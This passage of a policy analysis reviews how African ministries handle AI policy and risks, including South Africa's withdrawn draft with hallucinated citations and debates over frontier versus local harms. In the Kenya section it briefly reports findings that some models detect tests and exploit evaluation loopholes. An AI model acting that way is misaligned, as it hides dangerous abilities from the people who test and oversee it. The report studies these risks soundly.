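By 4 December the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). The full Senate still has to make the final decision. *The Artificial Intelligence Bill*, a page on Mzalendo's parliamentary monitoring site, lists the bill as awaiting its second reading, with no recorded vote.

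The recommendation is defensible and fits the OECD's advice against rushing to legislate. But amendments could have dealt with the harshest penalties, and if the Senate agrees to wait, the offence of making harmful deepfakes is unlikely to be in force by Kenya's general election in August 2027. A government technical committee has separately proposed a national framework against AI-enabled cyber threats, including deepfakes, according to Whitehead's *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes* (2026). For now, the timing of any AI law depends largely on how soon Kabogo finishes his policy.

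### South Africa

Solly Malatsi became South Africa's minister of communications and digital technologies in July 2024. His department published a policy framework that August and developed it into a full draft policy. Cabinet approved the draft for public comment, and the department published it in the Government Gazette on 10 April 2026, with comments due by 10 June. The plan was to finish the policy by the end of March 2027 and then introduce strategies for individual sectors, according to Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026).

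The draft proposed seven new institutions, including a National AI Commission, an AI Ethics Board, a National AI Safety Institute and an AI Insurance Superfund, TechCentral reported. It also called for the state to weigh the interests of future generations when it promotes AI.

Two weeks after publication, the news outlet News24 reported that some of the references did not exist. Several credited articles to journals that had never published them, according to TechCabal's *South Africa delays AI policy to 2027 after citation scandal forces rethink* (2026). As many as six were affected. Language models often make this kind of mistake, known as hallucination. They produce text that resembles their training data, and a made-up citation can have a plausible author, title and journal.

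Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the most plausible explanation was that staff had included AI-generated citations without checking them, and he promised consequences for those responsible for drafting and quality control. In SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" because it had damaged the credibility of the whole document. He was right, because readers could no longer tell which proposals rested on real research, even though six bad references do not make the proposals wrong.

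He gave a fuller account at the GovTech conference in September. He said he had given the department "very, very robust" feedback from the first draft onwards, Schutters (2026) reported in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. But nobody had examined the list of sources. Whitehead (2026) used the quote "We didn't interrogate the bibliography" as a headline. This is believable, since ministers rarely read footnotes, but it means that the draft passed through the department, the minister's office and cabinet without anyone looking up the sources.

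Cabinet did not approve the formal withdrawal until early June, and the notice appeared in the Gazette on 12 June, two days after the comment period would have ended. By then the department had suspended two officials while it investigated, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). It had also begun enforcing a policy on how its staff use AI.

Malatsi appointed a panel of seven independent experts to review the draft, recommend changes and replace the faulty citations. The panel only advises him, and a team in the department writes the new text. ITWeb reported that when the department briefed Parliament's communications committee in May, members were dissatisfied with its explanation of what had gone wrong.

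The timetable has since slipped. In May the department expected to send a new draft to cabinet by November 2026 and publish it for comment in January 2027. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that by the autumn the cabinet date had moved to March 2027, with public comment to follow. If the department again allows two months for comments, they will close around June 2027, a year later than first planned. The final policy is very unlikely to be ready before the second half of that year.

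TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026) reports that officials working on the redraft told the committee in November that they had no mandate to brief it. At the same time, the committee was considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act. Kenya's senators have heard that a law should wait for a policy, but South African MPs may decide that the policy is taking too long. Malatsi has good reason to be careful with the second draft, but keeping Parliament uninformed is harder to justify, because the first draft failed for lack of outside checking.

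### Zambia and Zimbabwe

Zambia is an exception to the usual division of work, because its Ministry of Technology and Science leads on AI. Felix Mutati was the minister when Zambia produced its strategy, before the general election of August 2026. The OECD's entry on the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy of Zambia 2024–2026* (2026) dates it 2024–2026 in the title but 2025–2027 in the description, so the strategy either expires this month or has another year to run.

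The strategy's priorities are skills, infrastructure, data and research, and the use of AI in farming, health, education, mining, finance and public services. A National AI Council gives strategic guidance, and working groups handle individual sectors. The strategy also provides for performance indicators and public evaluations at its midpoint and end. It acknowledges a starting point of too few specialists, limited infrastructure, scattered data and no rules specific to AI.

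In Zimbabwe, the minister of ICT, postal and courier services is responsible for AI. Tatenda Mavetera took that post in September 2023 and held it when the government approved the National AI Strategy 2026–2030 in October 2025. President Emmerson Mnangagwa launched the strategy on 13 March 2026. According to the trade news site CoinGeek, it is meant to bring AI into farming and public services, offer businesses incentives to adopt it, and strengthen the laws that protect citizens. Its stated aim is to move Zimbabwe from an economy based on natural resources to one based on knowledge. Zimbabwe approved an AI charter in November.

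### Uganda and Ghana

Uganda first addressed AI in its 2020 strategy for the "fourth industrial revolution", which treats AI as one of several new technologies, alongside robotics and connected devices. Officials began work on a separate AI strategy under Chris Baryomunsi, who became minister of ICT and national guidance in 2021. Uganda held elections in January 2026.

Ghanaian officials drafted a ten-year strategy for 2023–2033 with help from Smart Africa and GIZ, the German agency that also worked on Rwanda's policy. Samuel Nartey George, who now chairs the AU ministers' committee, inherited the draft when he became minister in early 2025. It was written in 2022, before nearly all public use of chatbots, so its content needed revising.

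### Measuring delivery

Comparisons between these countries mostly measure preparation. Eleanya (2026) reported in *Nigeria becomes Africa's highest-ranked country for Responsible AI* that Nigeria ranked first in Africa, ahead of Egypt and Kenya, in a global index of responsible AI published in 2026. The index appears to be a new edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI. For the first edition, in 2024, researchers in 138 countries and territories gathered evidence on 19 topics, such as bias, children's rights and public procurement. They looked for government frameworks, government action, and work by universities and civil society.

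That method can show whether a government has taken a subject seriously. It is less useful for showing whether a farmer in Kano gets better advice or a patient in Kisumu gets a faster diagnosis. A country can also rise in the ranking by publishing documents, which is easier for ICT ministers than changing how a hospital works.

At the OECD's Nairobi workshop, officials described their own experience. They had little reason to exaggerate how poorly their ministries coordinate, but they were less well placed to judge the results of their own programmes. If Zambia publishes its final evaluation on time, it could be among the first of the seven countries to report results against indicators it set in advance.

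## What the ministers have said about the risks of AI

ICT ministers mostly talk about AI to promote it. The risks they mention are usually ones their ministries already deal with, such as misuse of personal data, jobs that change faster than workers' skills, cyberattacks and dependence on foreign suppliers.

The ministers' speeches mention loss of control less often. This is when an advanced AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. By signing the Bletchley Declaration, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and that problems of control were one possible cause.

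The ministers' remarks below do not return to loss of control, but they do not show what any minister thinks about it. The remarks are few, nearly all date from 2026, and none comes from the Bletchley or Seoul summits. None is by Amr Talaat, Egypt's minister until February 2026, or by Kenya's William Kabogo.

### Data, jobs and dependence

Bosun Tijani, Nigeria's minister, warned about the misuse of personal data at a news conference for Global Privacy Day in Abuja on 28 January 2026. "When we lose trust in this sector, people will be discouraged" from relying on digital tools, he said, according to Quick News Africa's *Nigeria’s digital economy must be built on trust, data privacy, says Minister* (2026). He was discussing the digital economy as a whole rather than AI in particular. Nigeria can already act on this risk because it has a data protection law and a commission to enforce it. The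 commission's head said it had completed 246 investigations into breaches, which resulted in 11 enforcement actions.

In April, Solly Malatsi spoke about the false references that led him to withdraw South Africa's draft AI policy. Unchecked AI errors are a smaller risk than most of those discussed in the policy literature, but Malatsi is the only one of these ministers with direct experience of them.

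Tijani raised the risk of exclusion in July, when he announced the ATLAS Network to improve AI's poor support for African languages. Missing data is a large part of that problem.

Rwanda's Paula Ingabire warned on 21 October that technology was changing how people work across the economy, allAfrica reported. She was speaking at an event in Kigali where about 10,000 people came to meet President Paul Kagame. She was talking about technology in general and expected it to make farmers and tailors more productive. She urged young Rwandans to learn skills online instead of posting pictures and comparing themselves with others. Her advice leaves much of the adjustment to individual workers, although she also said that businesses needed to expand and hire more people.

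In November ministers spoke about dependence. Ghana's Samuel Nartey George called for a common African voice on 3 November out of concern about dependence on rules made elsewhere. About two weeks later Mondli Gungubele, South Africa's deputy communications minister, said in a keynote at the Africa Tech Festival in Cape Town that "adoption is not the same as ownership" (Tredger 2026, *Africa urged to cement digital sovereignty*). He complained that much of the value created by African users' data leaves the continent, and he asked African financial institutions to invest in data centres and networks.

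Gungubele also welcomed tens of billions of rands of planned investment in data centres, part of it from global cloud companies. Foreign-owned data centres can supply local companies with computing power, but they add to the dependence he wants to reduce. Namibia's Emma Theofelus has called for sensitive data to be kept in the country, which would address only part of that dependence.

### Egypt's minister before the Senate

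Egypt's communications minister, Raafat Hindi, gave a longer account of AI and security to the Senate's defence and national security committee on 9 June 2026. Moawad (2026), in *MCIT*, attributes the speech to the "Acting Minister", almost certainly by mistake. Hindi had been minister since February, and both El Watan News' *وزير الاتصالات أمام «الشيوخ»* (2026) and El-Sayed (2026), in *وزير الاتصالات*, name him as the speaker and call him minister.

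The session was about using AI to strengthen national security. Hindi told the senators that states had to prepare for the rapid changes AI was bringing. He said a country's ability to use AI now affected the balance of power between states. The main danger he described was therefore that Egypt might fall behind. He also called AI one of the most important means of achieving digital sovereignty.

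He was also concerned about cyberattacks. He called cybersecurity an inseparable part of national security and said the telecoms regulator was using AI to improve its computer emergency centre, EG-CERT. Earlier that week the ministry had presented its cybersecurity strategy at CAISEC, a conference in Cairo. The strategy aims to protect critical infrastructure and make Egypt a regional hub for data and cloud services, as Moawad reported in *MCIT Advances Digital Sovereignty Strategy as Egypt Strengthens Cybersecurity Ambitions* (2026).

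Hindi told the committee that his ministry had founded an Egyptian Centre for Responsible AI at the end of 2025. The centre helps government bodies use AI safely and works on regulation that leaves room for innovation. This is useful, but it is different from testing whether a new foreign model is dangerous. His audience, a defence committee, may partly explain why he presented AI mainly as something the state should use.

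### Kenya's security officials and the International AI Safety Report

In Kenya, a prominent warning about cyberattacks came from another ministry's official, Raymond Omollo, the principal secretary for internal security. He told a conference in Naivasha that attacks on government institutions had increased and were costing billions of shillings a year. With a general election approaching, he was also worried about AI-generated material and online manipulation of public opinion, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Kenya's AI Policy, As the Government Sees It*. Ngugi reported that critics feared the government could turn its new powers against the public. The critics had some reason to worry, since the High Court had just struck down a law that let the government block websites without a court order.

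Hindi and Omollo both spoke before AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in the autumn of 2026. It is unclear whether any African ICT minister has responded to that rise.

Officials and academics discussed frontier AI more directly in September, at a presentation of the International AI Safety Report 2026 at Daystar University in Kenya. In the report, researchers assess the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI without recommending policies. Kimaiyo (2026), in *Kenya moves towards AI policy*, described the meeting and some of the findings, including that some models can now distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A developer could therefore release a model with dangerous abilities that its tests had missed. This matters a good deal to Kenya because it depends on other countries and companies for nearly all such testing.

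Emmanuel Kata, secretary of the ICT Security Directorate, represented the government. He said AI was growing fast and "the threats are also growing at an equal pace," and called for governance and monitoring. The university's vice-chancellor, Laban Ayiro, was more specific, listing misuse, malfunctions, effects on the labour market and risks to human autonomy. The Safety Report counts loss of control as a kind of malfunction, so Ayiro's list implicitly includes it.

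Kata also said that the public would be able to comment on Kenya's AI policy once Kabogo and his principal secretary had approved the draft. The ministry had already taken comments in July and August. He may have meant a second round of comments, but the discrepancy makes it harder to tell how close the policy is to being finished.

A week later Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said the country was working with other countries on a declaration about AI safety. They include Australia and Britain, and Kenya's main concern is protecting children, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Thigo is an ambassador and does not hold Kabogo's post. Kenya's most visible statements on AI safety in these months thus came from a civil servant, a diplomat and an internal security official.

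### Risks in the strategies

Governments cover more risks in their written policies than ministers do in these speeches. The drafters of the African Union's Continental AI Strategy sorted the main ones into four groups:

- **Environmental:** emissions, electronic waste, and the fresh water that data centres use for cooling.
- **System-level:** bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy.
- **Structural:** lost jobs, wider gender gaps, unequal access to AI and threats to intellectual property.
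- **African values:** disinformation, manipulated elections, unlawful surveillance, foreign influence and the misuse of indigenous knowledge.

They dealt with safety and security separately. They took the main threats from a British government paper prepared for the Bletchley summit: digital crimes such as fraud and cyberattack, synthetic media that weakens trust in government, and physical danger once AI runs infrastructure or weapons. They also described how AI could start a military crisis. If a system wrongly predicts a conflict, one side strengthens its defences, the other does the same, and each reaction provokes a stronger one.

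Neither the strategy's main list nor its safety section includes loss of control. The strategy does ask member states to regulate the safety and security of "advanced" AI systems. Its other remedies are mostly research and coordination. The AU Commission is to arrange African-led research on risks over the short, medium and long term, set up an expert group on peace and security, and hold an annual conference on AI safety. The strategy also calls for a centre of excellence on safety and stronger national cyber defences. These measures would help governments understand frontier AI and withstand some of its misuse, but would not let them inspect a model before its release or make a developer withdraw it.

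National strategies have a similar emphasis. The University of Cape Town's *A Review of Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) praises Kenya's aim of a robust governance framework and its eight guiding principles, but finds that the strategy neglects the place of indigenous communities. Kambua, writing for the digital policy organisation CIPESA, lists governance, ethics and investment among the strategy's priorities. Hindi told the Senate that the six pillars of Egypt's 2025 strategy are governance, technology, data, infrastructure, the wider AI ecosystem and skills. Neither list includes frontier AI as a separate priority, though both governments could deal with it under governance.

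South Africa's withdrawn draft came closer to addressing frontier AI by proposing a National AI Safety Institute. The next draft may or may not keep the proposal.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026) reviews 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements by African governments between 2023 and 2026, and the strategies of twelve countries and the AU. It finds few commitments to the monitoring and international coordination that longer-term risks require. The sample covers governments as a whole, so it is weak evidence about any one ICT minister. It is also better evidence about plans than about beliefs, because a government may worry about a risk without having a plan for it.

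### Which risks should come first

Some writers on African AI policy think governments should concentrate on exclusion, dependence and the harm AI already causes. Others, including several African AI safety researchers, think African countries are more exposed than most to severe harm from advanced AI and should prepare for it now.

The first group's most practical argument is that an ICT minister can pay for datasets in local languages, build a data centre or enforce a privacy law, but has almost no influence over how a company in California trains its next model. Missing out on AI is also already a problem. The Safety Report puts the share of people using AI below 10% across Africa, compared with more than half in some regions.

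Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* distinguishes the risks of models, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from the risks of deployment, such as discrimination, surveillance and failures in local languages. It argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a country where people cannot challenge its decisions, and that an agenda built around those tests would miss this harm.

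Brookings' *Is open access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries* warns that African developers who rely on open models are at the mercy of the companies that make them and the countries where those companies are based. With N-ATLAS, Nigeria accepted some dependence on Meta to reduce exclusion. It can keep using the version it has, so the main danger is losing access to better ones.

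Segun, Adams and colleagues argue in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) that AI's risks may be more severe in Africa, even though fewer people there use it, because of existing vulnerabilities and limited resources. Speakers at a September 2025 webinar on the paper gave weak cybersecurity, data literacy and governance as the main reasons, according to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025). Timcke writes in *AI security risk in Africa* that weak and uneven digital infrastructure exposes states to AI-powered attacks on critical services.

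This argument does not depend on how widely Africans use AI. A criminal abroad can use a frontier model to attack a Kenyan hospital that has never bought any AI, and the same attack does more damage where defences are poor. African governments also have little influence over the developers, so they can do little to reduce the danger at its source. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability. In August 2025, no African country had a dedicated AI safety institute.

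The evidence for their examples of harm is uneven. They write that AI-altered audio and automated accounts worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, but they cite a BBC article, published a month before the vote, about false claims over academic qualifications. The Ghanaian case is better documented. OpenAI reported banning the ChatGPT accounts of a self-described youth organisation that had used them to write comments and articles about the presidential election. This shows that the group tried to influence voters, but not that it succeeded. Both cases are far less severe than a successful attack on a power grid would be.

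Supporters of the first view can reply, largely correctly, that defending against fraud, hacking and election lies is ordinary cybersecurity and media policy, and that a poor country doesn't need a frontier AI programme to do it. But the safety researchers propose doing both. Their five-point plan begins with the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's harms, and also includes public education, tests in more than 25 African languages, an early warning system, an African AI Safety Institute and an annual AU forum.

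The two views overlap most on language. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* reports that large language models tend to make more false claims in African languages than in English. This is both a failure of inclusion and a safety problem, so a ministry that paid for better tests in Hausa or Kiswahili would help with both.

The harder disagreement is over whether African governments can influence frontier developers at all. In September 2026, Kenya signed a joint declaration on responsible AI and research with the American developer Anthropic, days after the company had named Kenya in a threat report (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). Such agreements may give a government earlier warnings and better contacts, but they fall far short of the power to block or change a model, and a country with few paying users has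 little commercial leverage. A common AU position would have more influence, so George's call for unity has a practical use here.

The case for preparing is therefore strongest for cyberattacks, because an ICT minister can strengthen emergency response teams without anyone else's agreement. Africa's exposure to a loss of control over AI is a good reason to take part in joint testing and international negotiations, but no single ministry could do much more on its own.

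Building local expertise would help with both. In October 2026 Eswatini launched an AI standards centre, partly to reduce dependence on outside assessments, according to Omelo's *Africa seeks control of AI safety as Eswatini launches standards centre*. Its main tasks are to help businesses adopt AI responsibly and to protect consumers. That work is much simpler than evaluating a frontier model, but it could train some of the people an African safety institute would need.
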